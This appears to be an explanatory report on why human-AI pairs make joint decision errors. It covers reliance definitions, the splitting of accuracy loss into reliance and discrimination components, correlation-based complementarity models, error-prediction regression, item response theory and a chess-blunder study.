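# Explaining the errors of human-AI decision-making with statistics and machine learning

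## What a joint error is and what could explain it

In human-AI decision-making, a person decides a case with the help of an AI system's output. For example, a radiologist might read an X-ray alongside a program's list of suspected findings, or a judge might set bail with a risk score in the case file. The person usually makes the final decision, but some organisations use a fixed rule, such as averaging the person's estimate with the system's. Either way, the result is a joint decision. A joint error is a joint decision that differs from the reference standard, the answer evaluators treat as correct.

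The separate accuracies of a person and an AI system don't determine how often their joint decisions will be wrong. A doctor who is right on 80% of cases alone might be right on 90% or on 78% when working with a system that scores 85% on its test set. The result depends on which cases each gets wrong and whose answer the doctor keeps when they differ. Researchers therefore collect many joint decisions, mark the wrong ones, and look for measured properties of the case, the person and the system that correlate with the errors. In this report, an error model is a statistical model that uses such properties to predict whether a decision will be wrong.

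Sorting the errors requires a record of five things: the case, the person's own judgement before seeing the AI's output, that output, the final decision, and the reference standard. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists marked which of 33 findings were present in 40 X-rays of dogs, with an AI tool giving a likelihood for every finding. Some participants saw the likelihoods from the start. The others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first and could then revise it, so only they left a record of their own judgement.

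The reference standard came from 10 to 13 expert radiologists who labelled the images independently, and a finding counted as present if at least half of them marked it. The researchers favoured images on which these experts agreed least, to make the task hard, and agreement was weak (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity). So a "joint error" in this experiment sometimes means that a participant sided with a large minority of experts. An error model fitted to such labels will partly learn where experts disagree.

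### The table of joint outcomes

On a yes/no question, the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing ways of naming these combinations. The table lists the names used from here on beside those from the view the paper calls "traditional". The last column gives an invented example of 1,000 cases.

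| Person alone | AI | Final decision | Name used here | "Traditional" name | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | both right | appropriate reliance | 700 |
| right | right | wrong | both right, then spoiled | under-reliance | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | appropriate reliance | 60 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | over-reliance | 40 |
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | appropriate reliance | 105 |
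| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | right | shared error, then corrected | appropriate reliance | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | shared error | over-reliance | 50 |

In the example, the person and the AI are both right on 700 cases and both wrong on 50. Only the person is right on 100, and only the AI on 150. Alone, the person would get 800 cases right and the AI 850. When they agree, the person keeps the shared answer. When they disagree, which happens on 250 cases, the person adopts the AI's answer on 105 of the 150 where the AI is right, but also on 40 of the 100 where the person was right, which leaves 60 of those correct. The pair is then right on 700 + 105 + 60 = 865 cases, more than either alone. This is complementary performance, and many pairs in experiments do not reach it.

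The 135 errors consist of 50 shared errors, 45 cases of under-reliance and 40 of over-reliance. Choosing between the person's answer and the AI's can't fix the 50 shared errors, so the pair could get at most 950 cases right this way. Telling the person to trust the AI more would reduce under-reliance but probably increase over-reliance.

The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI, here 145 of 250, or 58%. Researchers also use "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" to mean that this level is above or below its best value, which can conflict with the case-by-case usage. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses experiments in which the pair outperformed the person but not the AI. This suggests that people followed the AI too rarely, but the case-by-case count shows that most of the lost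 accuracy came from people accepting wrong advice. The paper resolves the conflict by formally splitting the losses.

### Why the person's own judgement has to come first

Without the table's first column, an observer sees 90 cases in which both the AI and the final decision were wrong. The traditional view counts all 90 as over-reliance, a rate of 60% on the AI's 150 wrong outputs. But the person would have got 50 of them wrong without the AI. In the other 40, the person gave up a correct answer, out of 100 cases in which they had one. The remaining columns can't distinguish these readings, because the same 90 errors would appear whether wrong advice had misled the person in all of those cases or in none.

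Successes are just as ambiguous. The final decision matches the AI on 805 of its 850 correct outputs, but this 95% overstates how often the person made good use of the advice, because on 700 of those they already had the answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* and concluded that only disagreements should count when measuring reliance. They also wanted the first judgement recorded because it matters ethically whether the advice led someone to abandon a correct answer or whether that person could not have solved the case anyway.

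Ten of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis follow the traditional view, and ten follow Schemmer and colleagues. The other two use a scheme in which "beneficial over-reliance" means replacing a wrong answer with the AI's correct one. Over-reliance rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without first checking the definitions.

Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI's output changes how they use it. The radiologists who gave a diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and Fogliato and colleagues report that they rarely revised a diagnosis. *Thinking Twice* (2026) describes a different reaction among 130 people who solved brain teasers with ChatGPT. Those who had to try on their own first went on to write more prompts, and they did better than both people who had help from the start and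 people who had none. The tasks and participants differ too much to tell which reaction is more typical. But 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments use the two-step procedure, so their rates may not apply to a clinic where the AI's output is on the screen from the beginning.

One solution is to estimate the missing judgement. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) fits a model of how people decide without AI, then represents the AI's help as a change to that model. This gives a probability that the person would have been right alone. The probability is useful over thousands of cases but is weak evidence about any single one.

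The table fits conversations with language models poorly because it assumes one piece of advice, one moment of decision and one right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a chatbot's influence spreads over many turns, that an answer can be partly right, and that personal advice often has no reference standard. They propose measuring how far a user's draft moves towards the model's text, and judging reliance by whether users reach their goal. Under their outcome-based definition, a user who relies on the model and misses the goal has over-relied. This raises the problem of the 90 cases again, because some of these users would have missed the goal anyway.

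### Features of the case, the user and the system

An error model can use case features as predictors, meaning properties of the item being decided on, such as its complexity. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that complexity affected how much people's accuracy changed after advice.

User features describe the person, such as their overall ability. Two people with the same overall score can still make different mistakes. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups image labelers by the mistakes they tend to make. One group might often mistake horses for deer and birds for planes. For each group, it estimates a table of probabilities, such as the probability that a member answers "deer" when the correct label is "horse".

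System features are features of the AI and its display. In the explanation-style experiment, people who saw similar examples alongside the advice switched to correct advice more often than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. The people who saw examples also kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. One change to a display can thus reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, though the confidence intervals are wide (0.3 to 32.9% for the gain, 1.0 to 24.6% for the loss).

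Features also interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The AI was trained either on balanced data or on data with too many dengue cases. The user feature was base rate neglect, the habit of giving too little weight to how common a disease is. Training the AI on skewed data and base rate neglect reinforced each other, whereas balanced data could help to correct the neglect. A model that adds a "user effect" to a "system effect" would not capture this interaction. The sample is small and the patients are fictitious, so the size of the effect is unknown. Fogliato and colleagues found that showing the AI's output early moved veterinary radiologists' judgements towards it, but hardly at all for findings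 critical to the animal's life, which is also an interaction.

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern to learn. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to follow either the person or the AI, whichever is better on average, and case features would not help predict where the AI fails.

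### How people and machine-learning models differ

The features worth measuring depend on why the person and the AI would fail on different cases. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts the possible differences between the two by four parts of a decision: task definition, input, internal processing and output.

Under task definition, the human and the model may have different objectives. A banker deciding on a loan may care about the relationship with the client as well as the risk of default. Or the model may predict a stand-in for what matters. Rastogi and colleagues cite a hospital tool that used the cost of patients' past care to represent their need for care, which contributed to worse decisions for Black patients. If evaluators also used cost as the reference standard, they would count a doctor who judged need correctly as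 wrong.

People and models can have different inputs. For example, a doctor can see the patient in the room, while the model has only the coded record. Their inputs also include different past experience, because the model is trained on a very large number of examples of one narrow task, while a person has a lifetime of varied ones. People and models also process information differently. People rely on beliefs about causes, which let them learn from a few examples and often cope better with unfamiliar cases, but can also lead them to see causes that are not there. People are also poor at perceiving small numerical differences.

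Output includes the actions available to the human and the model, and how consistent their answers are. A screener who takes calls about child maltreatment can phone other people for more information, while the model may only be able to recommend investigating or not. People also sometimes give different answers to an identical case on different days, and no feature of the case explains that part of their error. Standard models give the same answer every time. This contrast excludes randomised models, such as chatbots that sample their answers.

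The taxonomy lists candidate explanations but doesn't show that any of them applies to a given pair. To show how one could be studied, Rastogi and colleagues simulated a "human" and a "machine" that each predicted a number from some of ten features, then computed the best weighted average of the two predictions. When the two had no features in common, the best average tended to blend both predictions on each case, but when they shared eight, it leaned more towards using only one. Both were linear formulas, so the result concerns the information each had and doesn't show how a real person reacts to advice.

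### Four meanings of "why did it err?"

Suppose a radiologist marks a finding correctly, then withdraws it after seeing that the AI gives it a low likelihood. Someone who asks why may want to know what predicts such errors. An error model might show that they are common on blurred images, which is enough to flag the next blurred image for a second look.

Errors may be more common on blurred images without blur being the cause. Blurred images may come mostly from emergency cases, which radiologists read in a hurry, and then sharper images would prevent few errors. A causal claim is about what would have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same. Experiments test such claims by changing only that one thing, as Fogliato and colleagues did with the order of display.

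Responsibility is also a separate matter. The first judgement is relevant to it for the ethical reason Schemmer and colleagues give. But researchers who study advice-taking usually define the person who decides as responsible, and a regression cannot determine whether a hospital that allowed four minutes per image shares the blame.

Finally, one may ask what would have prevented the error. A remedy need not address the cause, since a second reader might have caught a mistake that blur produced. But a remedy that does target the cause is wasted if the cause was misidentified. Guo and colleagues distinguish people who misjudge how accurate the AI is from people who know its accuracy but do not think each case through. Telling people the AI's accuracy may help the first group, while the second needs better incentives or a display that makes them stop and think. Remedies can also have side effects.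 In Fogliato's study, radiologists who had to give their own judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

### Explaining the pair and explaining the output

"Explanation" has another established meaning in this field. Explainable AI methods show a user why a system gave a particular output, for instance by highlighting the words or pixels that most influenced it. An error model instead explains the errors that the person and the AI make together, and its readers are more often the people who run or evaluate the system than the person making the decision.

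Many researchers hoped that users who saw the AI's reasons would notice when those reasons were bad. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews the experiments and concludes that explanations have rarely produced complementary performance. A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in its two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The gain is therefore not evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. An error model has to treat an on-screen explanation like any other system feature and estimate its effect on each kind of error.

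## Theory: where a human-AI pair loses accuracy

In the example of 1,000 cases, the pair made 85 errors on cases where either the person or the AI had the right answer. Some were unavoidable because nobody knew at the time which was right. Guo and colleagues therefore compare the pair with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how often each source is right on each kind of case and picks the answer more likely to be right. They divide the pair's shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss from following it on the wrong cases.

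### Splitting the loss in the 1,000 cases

Suppose the display marks each AI output as confident or unsure. Of the 250 disagreements, 150 have outputs marked confident, and the AI is right on 120 of these. The other 100 have outputs marked unsure, and the AI is right on 30. On a yes/no question, the person is right whenever the AI they disagree with is wrong, which happens in 30 of the confident cases and 70 of the unsure ones. The person follows the AI on 123 of the confident cases and 22 of the unsure ones.

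| Quantity | Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | always follow the better single source, here the AI | 0.850 |
| Rational benchmark | follow the AI when it is confident and the person when it is unsure | 0.890 |
| Benchmark at the observed reliance level | the best result possible when following the AI in exactly 145 disagreements | 0.887 |
| Observed | what the pair did | 0.865 |

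The baseline is the best a rational decision-maker could do without looking at individual cases. The same decision-maker using the confidence marks would get 120 of the confident disagreements and 70 of the unsure ones right. Adding the 700 cases on which both sources are right gives 890 correct decisions. The gap between benchmark and baseline, 0.040, is the most the pair could gain over the better of its two members.

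The benchmark follows the AI in 150 of 250 disagreements, a reliance level of 60%. The person's level is 58%, so on average this person slightly under-relies. To measure the resulting loss, Guo and colleagues limit the rational decision-maker to the person's reliance level. They rank the disagreements by the AI's advantage over the person and have the decision-maker follow the AI in the top 145. This leaves out five confident cases. In each, the AI has an 80% chance of being right and the person 20%, so leaving them out reduces the expected number of correct answers by three. The reliance loss is 0.003 / 0.040, or 7.5% of the possible gain.

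The person also followed the AI in 145 disagreements but got 22 fewer cases right than the rational decision-maker with the same limit, because 22 of the 145 were unsure cases. Keeping their own answer on one of those would gain 0.4 correct answers on average, and following the AI on a confident case where they had not followed it would gain another 0.6. Each swap would therefore add one correct answer on average, so the discrimination loss is 0.022 / 0.040, or 55%. The pair achieved the remaining 37.5% of the possible gain.

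Telling this person to trust the AI more would recover three cases at best, while getting them to use the confidence marks could recover 22. The earlier count of 45 under-reliance and 40 over-reliance errors does not show this difference. Guo and colleagues warn that in practice, an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. They measure loss in payoff rather than in reliance levels because, if both sources were guessing, every reliance level would do equally badly, and even a large deviation from the "best" one would not reduce the payoff.

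*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes a theorem that a pair can't achieve complementarity if its output is always either the person's answer or the AI's. The theorem must use a stricter standard than complementary performance as defined here, because the pair in the example always picks one of the two answers and still beats both averages. The theorem would hold, for instance, if the pair had to beat the better of the two answers on each case.

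### Estimating the benchmark

With two confidence marks, an analyst can estimate the benchmark by counting how often each source is right under each mark. But real cases are texts, images or patient files, and no two are the same. If the analyst treats every case as its own kind, there is only one observation per kind, and the "rational" decision-maker picks whichever source turned out to be right. In the example, this would raise the benchmark to 0.950 and the benchmark at the observed reliance level to 0.945. Without any change in behaviour, the reliance loss would then be 5% and the discrimination loss 80%, and the pair would seem to have achieved only 15% of the possible gain.

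Guo and colleagues use this overfitted figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases with the k-means algorithm and find the better source within each cluster. Clustering discards information, so a rational decision-maker who saw the full cases could do at least as well. More clusters raise the estimated benchmark, but too many make it overfit, so the researchers check the estimate on held-out data and choose a number of clusters that balances a higher benchmark against overfitting. They repeat the calculation on resampled data to get a range for each quantity. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound leads to the same conclusions.

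On-screen explanations don't change the benchmark, because they are computed from the case and the AI's output, which the rational decision-maker already knows how to use. In this framework, explanations can only help by bringing real people closer to the benchmark.

### An experiment with almost nothing to gain

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid crowd workers. A simple word-based classifier was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews, while people alone were right about half the time. In each condition, 80 participants judged 20 reviews each with one type of help. Relative to no help, showing the AI's label raised accuracy by about 21%, and showing the label with a statement of the AI's accuracy raised it by about 46%. Because people started near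 50%, both results were well below the classifier's 87%.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and found that always following the AI did better than the participants in every condition that showed the AI's label. The rational benchmark was barely higher than this baseline, because people's own answers added almost no information. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the general point that when an AI is more accurate than people, they can improve by always following it, which raises the question of why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, a person is involved at all.

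The re-analysis also compares two displays, one that highlighted the words that weighed most in the AI's output and one that stated the AI's accuracy. Reliance loss was similar for both, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy statement. Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped people tell where the AI was better than they were. That explanation is doubtful, since the statement gave the same 87% for every review and so didn't indicate which labels were wrong. Perhaps it made people override the AI only when they were sure. But Lai and Tan found that an accuracy statement made people follow the AI more even when the stated accuracy was poor. Both losses are also fractions of a tiny possible gain, so small differences in accuracy look large.

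### The value of the AI's information, minus a penalty

Guo's baseline is the better of the two sources. A hospital that already employs doctors may instead want to know whether an AI improves on the doctors alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, prove that the effect of assistance is the difference between two quantities:

effect of assistance = value of the AI's information − penalty for misusing it

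The value is how much the best use of both sources would improve on the best use of the person's information alone. The penalty is the average distance between the best decision and the person's actual decision. Assistance does harm when the penalty is larger than the value. The theorem covers squared error and other "Bregman" losses, for which this distance has an exact meaning. The same subtraction also works for counts of right and wrong answers, though the theorem does not cover them. The person in the example gets 800 cases right alone and 865 with the AI, and could get 890. The effect of 65 is a value of 90 minus a penalty of 25, and the penalty is the sum of the 3 and 22 cases found above.

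The theorem assumes that the person working alone makes perfect use of their own information. A tired or careless doctor does worse, and an AI might catch some of the resulting mistakes. A before-and-after comparison in a hospital would include these improvements, so its result could be better than the identity predicts.

The value of an AI's advice depends on what the person already knows. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on a flag from just one of them, without knowing the other's result, a patient's chance of disease is 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, and their information is independent, the chance is 83.1%. An AI that would be nearly useless alone can therefore be valuable to this doctor. But a very accurate AI may add almost nothing if it reads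 the same X-ray as an expert.

Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI that each have some of the clues in a pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. They assume signal dependence neglect (which they call correlation neglect), meaning that the person treats the AI's output as entirely new evidence and so counts the shared clues twice.

A person who double counts the overlap still benefits from any AI if the overlap is below 50%. With a higher overlap, a weak AI does harm. The paper plots a case in which the person's information is as precise as the background knowledge about how such cases turn out, where precision is the inverse of the error variance. At an overlap of 67%, an AI with less than 68% of the person's precision makes the person's decisions worse. If the AI has between 68% and about 110% of the person's precision, the assisted person does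 better than either alone. Above that, the AI alone does better than the assisted person. With an overlap above 75%, the assisted person never does better than both the AI and the unassisted person. A person who allowed for the overlap correctly would always gain from the AI, so the harm comes entirely from double counting. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real domains to future work, so these percentages illustrate a mechanism and don't predict results for any clinic.

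Amin and colleagues expect the overlap to stay roughly constant as AI improves, because a better system draws more clues from the same pool in the same proportions. In their model, the correlation between the two errors still rises, because it equals the overlap times the square root of the AI's precision relative to the person's. If the AI's precision quadruples and the overlap stays constant, the correlation doubles. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* also argues that AI predictions should become more accurate and more correlated with people's, but because data will come to include more of what people use. It differs from Amin and colleagues on whether AI systems will gain access to the clues that only people have now, and they accept that the overlap would change if that happened.

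### How much correlation a pair can afford

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) derives a condition on correlated errors and tests it on image recognition. In the study, 145 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, and five neural networks classified the same images. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, so nobody saw any advice. The paper also uses "complementarity" differently, to mean that a human-machine pair is more accurate than either a pair of humans or a pair of machines.

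In their model, each classifier has a signal strength, which is how far the right label stands out from the noise. For a person of strength h and a machine of strength m whose errors have correlation ρ, the strength of the pair is

√[(h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)]

The same formula gives the strength of a pair of humans or a pair of machines, and the mixed pair wins if it is stronger than both. When humans and machines are equally strong, the mixed pair wins if the correlation between a human and a machine is lower than both the correlation between two humans and the correlation between two machines. The estimates met this condition, with a correlation of around 0.4 between a human and a machine, around 0.7 between two humans, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines.

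When strengths differ, a lower correlation may not be enough for the mixed pair to win. Steyvers and colleagues compute their predicted region with correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for humans and 0.71 for machines. By the formula, a weaker human then needs at least 72% of the machine's strength for the mixed pair to win, and a weaker machine needs at least 79% of the human's. If humans and machines were uncorrelated, these requirements would drop to 41% and 48%. In the experiment, mixed pairs likewise won only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy differences.

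Higher correlation can even help if one member is much weaker than the other. The weaker member's answers then mostly reveal noise that both share, which a statistical rule can subtract but a person taking advice probably can't. The rule also uses confidence ratings and data on which labels each source often confuses. On the most distorted images, this information raised the accuracy of mixed pairs from 63.6% to 74.8%. Steyvers's results therefore describe the information available in the two sets of answers, and a person who sees only the AI's label will probably extract less of it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the statistical model to language models, measuring their confidence by the probability they assign to each answer's text.

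### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The rational decision-makers discussed so far know how accurate the AI is on each kind of case, but nobody knows this for a new model or a new task. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone can use an AI's forecasts and be certain of doing no worse on average than without them. They assume this person knows how accurate his or her own forecasts are and how the AI's forecasts relate to them, but not how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth.

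If the decision-maker knew that too, any new information in the AI's forecasts would be useful. Without that knowledge, an improvement is still guaranteed if the AI's forecasts track the truth to at least some known minimum degree and its errors aren't positively correlated with the person's. The decision-maker can then adjust their own forecast by adding a small, cautious multiple of the part of the AI's forecast that theirs doesn't predict. If the errors are positively correlated, an improvement can be guaranteed only if the AI is good enough, or the person's forecasts noisy enough, to outweigh the correlation. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person's forecasts only when those were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder see this as a shift towards replacing the person.

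Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with GPT-5's. The errors had a correlation of 0.963 on ForecastBench, a collection of forecasting questions, and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The first figure probably overstates how similar the reasoning is, because two forecasters who both say 60% on a yes/no question are both off by 0.6 if the event doesn't happen, whatever their reasons. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's. On ForecastBench, a prompt asking for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlation to 0.498, but the other four prompts raised it slightly. On the survey experiments, all three prompts lowered it, but only the contrarian one made it negative (−0.338). With that prompt, squared error fell from 0.00524 to 0.00490. On ForecastBench, recalibrating the human forecasts had already reduced squared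 error from 0.514 to 0.154, and the best prompt reduced it only to 0.153. Later models may make different errors, so the correlations would have to be measured again.

### Four places where a decision can go wrong

Discrimination loss shows that a person followed the AI on the wrong cases but not why. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, divide a decision into four steps, each with its own loss. In the example, these could look as follows:

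- **Prior loss:** the person starts with wrong beliefs, for instance that a confident AI is right in only half of the disagreements when it is right in 80%.
- **Receiver loss:** the person doesn't notice the confidence mark or misreads it.
- **Updating loss:** the person reads the mark correctly but combines it badly with their own judgement. Automation neglect and signal dependence neglect both belong here.
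- **Optimisation loss:** the person concludes that the AI is probably right but keeps their own answer anyway, perhaps from fatigue or because they misjudge the cost of a mistake.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to all four losses, and a remedy for one, such as a clearer display, may do little for the others.

Hullman and colleagues recommend separating the losses by asking participants for probabilities as well as decisions, and paying them under a rule that rewards honest answers the most on average. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone who gives the AI an 80% chance of being right but still rejects its answer has made an error after forming their belief. The paper does not establish the conditions under which all four losses can be estimated, though experiments with radiologists have measured belief errors directly.

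### What the split assumes

A loss is only defined relative to a payoff, and the person must know what that payoff is. Hullman and colleagues use an invented study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Under one of their scoring rules, booking a flight that turns out to be late is penalized more than any other mistake, so people should decline a flight when its chance of delay exceeds about 36%. Someone who declines a flight with a 40% chance of delay is therefore choosing correctly, but a researcher who only counts wrong predictions would mark that choice as an error whenever the flight is on time, which is 60% of the time.

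Participants also need enough information to work out the best choice. In a version of the flight study where they never learn how common delays are, even a rational participant couldn't work it out, so calling participants biased would be unjustified. Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 had given participants the necessary information in at least one condition.

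The framework also requires the person's first judgement. Lai and Tan's participants gave only one answer per review, so the re-analysis had to draw the "human" answer from the distribution of people's answers to the same review. This ignores anything a particular participant knew that others didn't. Asking for a first judgement can also change how the loss divides between reliance and discrimination. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton on predicting re-arrest, in which some participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's. These participants had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, although accuracy hardly differed.

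When the decision is a number, a person can also settle on a value between their own estimate and the AI's, which may be more accurate than either. A benchmark that only allows a choice between the two estimates would then be too low.

Finally, the split assumes that behaviour is stable. Suppose the person in the example distrusts the AI at first and follows it in 50 of the first 125 disagreements, then comes to trust it and follows it in 95 of the last 125. The total is still 145, and it can still consist of 123 confident and 22 unsure cases, with 49 and 1 in the first half and 74 and 21 in the second. Accuracy is still 0.865. But if an analyst computes the benchmark separately for each half, the reliance loss rises from 7.5% to 57.5% and the discrimination loss falls from 55% to 5%. Nearly all of the loss then comes from trusting the AI too little in the first half and too much in the second.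 Guo and colleagues apply the reliance constraint to each participant separately, which accounts for differences between people but not for changes in one person during the session. Such changes are likely whenever participants learn the right answer after each case, since even a rational person would adjust to that feedback.

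## Decision records with known answers: models that predict errors

Splitting the loss shows how much accuracy a human-AI pair loses by following the AI on the wrong cases, but not which cases, people or displays are involved. To find out, analysts fit an error model to past decisions with known answers.

### Building an error model

The analyst first has to define the error, and the definition determines which cases belong in the data. In the earlier example, over-reliance was possible in only 100 of the 1,000 cases, so a model of over-reliance fitted to all 1,000 would mostly predict when the AI is wrong.

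A model that has to warn people before they decide can use only features that are measurable by then. This excludes, for example, the time they spent on the case.

The usual starting point is logistic regression, which works with the odds of an error (the probability of an error divided by the probability of none). It adds up the effects of the features on the logarithm of these odds:

log-odds(error) = α + βx + γz + δw + η₁xz + η₂xw + η₃zw + u + v

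Here x is a case feature such as blur, z is a user feature such as being a beginner, and w is a system feature such as an on-screen explanation. Each equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. The constant α gives the error rate when all three are absent, and β, γ and δ are the effects of each feature alone. The η terms are interactions, the extra effect of having two features together. The terms u and v stand for whatever makes one person or one case more error-prone than the measured features predict. Analysts usually treat them as random effects, which pulls the estimate for a person with few recorded decisions towards the average.

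Suppose experienced readers err on 10% of sharp images, and β is 0.69, so blur doubles the odds of an error. They then err on 18% of blurred images. If γ is also 0.69, beginners err on 18% of sharp images and, without an interaction, on 31% of blurred ones. An η₁ of 0.69 would raise that 31% to 47%. Even when η₁ is zero, blur adds 8 percentage points to the error rate of experienced readers and 13 to that of beginners, so the absence of an interaction in log-odds doesn't mean that blur raises everyone's error rate by the same amount.

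The analyst then tests the model on data not used to fit it. If the model is meant for new staff, the test data should also come from new people, because the model may only have learned which of the current staff make many mistakes. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026), which uses people's behaviour to predict how well their work with AI turns out, splits its data by user, so the people in the test set are new to the model.

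Accuracy is a poor test of a model when errors are rare. If 5% of decisions are wrong, a model that never predicts an error is 95% accurate. One solution is to discard correct decisions until the two groups are equal in size, but this inflates the predicted risks. In this example, if a model fitted to the balanced data gives a case a 75% risk of error, the actual risk is about 14%.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

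A doctor who takes the hardest referrals may be right less often than a less able colleague. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the cases and the ability of the people at the same time. In its two-parameter form,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is ability, b is difficulty, and a is discrimination, which is how sharply the case separates able from less able people. (This has nothing to do with discrimination loss.) With a = 1, a person has a 50% chance of being right on a case whose difficulty equals their ability, and a 73% chance on one that is a unit easier. Only the gap between θ and b affects the predictions, so the analyst has to anchor the scale. *AUDITA* (2026), a dataset for comparing people and AI systems on questions about audio, gives setting the mean ability to zero as an example.

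The method needs at least some cases to be judged by more than one person. If each patient sees only one doctor, a wrong diagnosis could mean a hard case or a weak doctor, and we can't tell which from the data. Measured features of the cases can partly make up for this lack of overlap. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) uses an "explanatory" item response model, which predicts a task's difficulty from how long people need for it and which family of tasks it belongs to. *Principal Trait Analysis* similarly predicts ability from user traits and difficulty from task traits in coding sessions with AI.

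*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two respondents with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on questions with different discrimination. This is because the two-parameter model weights each right answer in proportion to the question's discrimination.

Researchers also fit these models to people and AI systems together. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that Gor and colleagues fitted to the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems. It also describes a study that compared four language models with three physicians and treated repeated runs of a model as separate respondents. Repeated runs tend to make the same mistakes, so they add less information than the same number of different people would. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in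 *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods assume.

### Chess endgames

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess decisions that are hard even for experts but have answers known with certainty. For positions with at most six pieces, programmers have worked backwards from every possible final position and stored the result of perfect play in a "tablebase". The strongest chess programs can't guarantee that their evaluation of a position is right, even though they beat any human. A move is an error, or blunder, if it turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Anderson and colleagues left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse.

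The study used 24.6 million decisions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server, and another 880,000 from about a million tournament games between top players. None of these players had AI help, so the study concerns the person's own errors, which are the first column in the table of joint outcomes.

The researchers measured skill by a player's Elo rating. A player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 0.91 per game on average, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. They measured time by the seconds left on the clock in games with three minutes per player. They measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they call the blunder potential. A position with ten legal moves, six of them blunders, has a blunder potential of 0.6.

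Difficulty mattered far more than skill or time. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, players of every rating blundered less often at a given blunder potential than the highest-rated of them did at a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700 blundered more at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left and a blunder potential of 0.4 did better than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left and a blunder potential of 0.8. Anderson and colleagues relate this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain performance by the person and overlook the situation.

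A simple formula roughly fits the curves. Suppose a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. At blunder potential p, the chance of a blunder is then p / (c − (c − 1)p). The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, this gives error rates of 6% and 1%, and at 0.9 it gives 38% and 8%. In log-odds, the formula becomes

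log-odds(blunder) = log-odds(p) − log(c)

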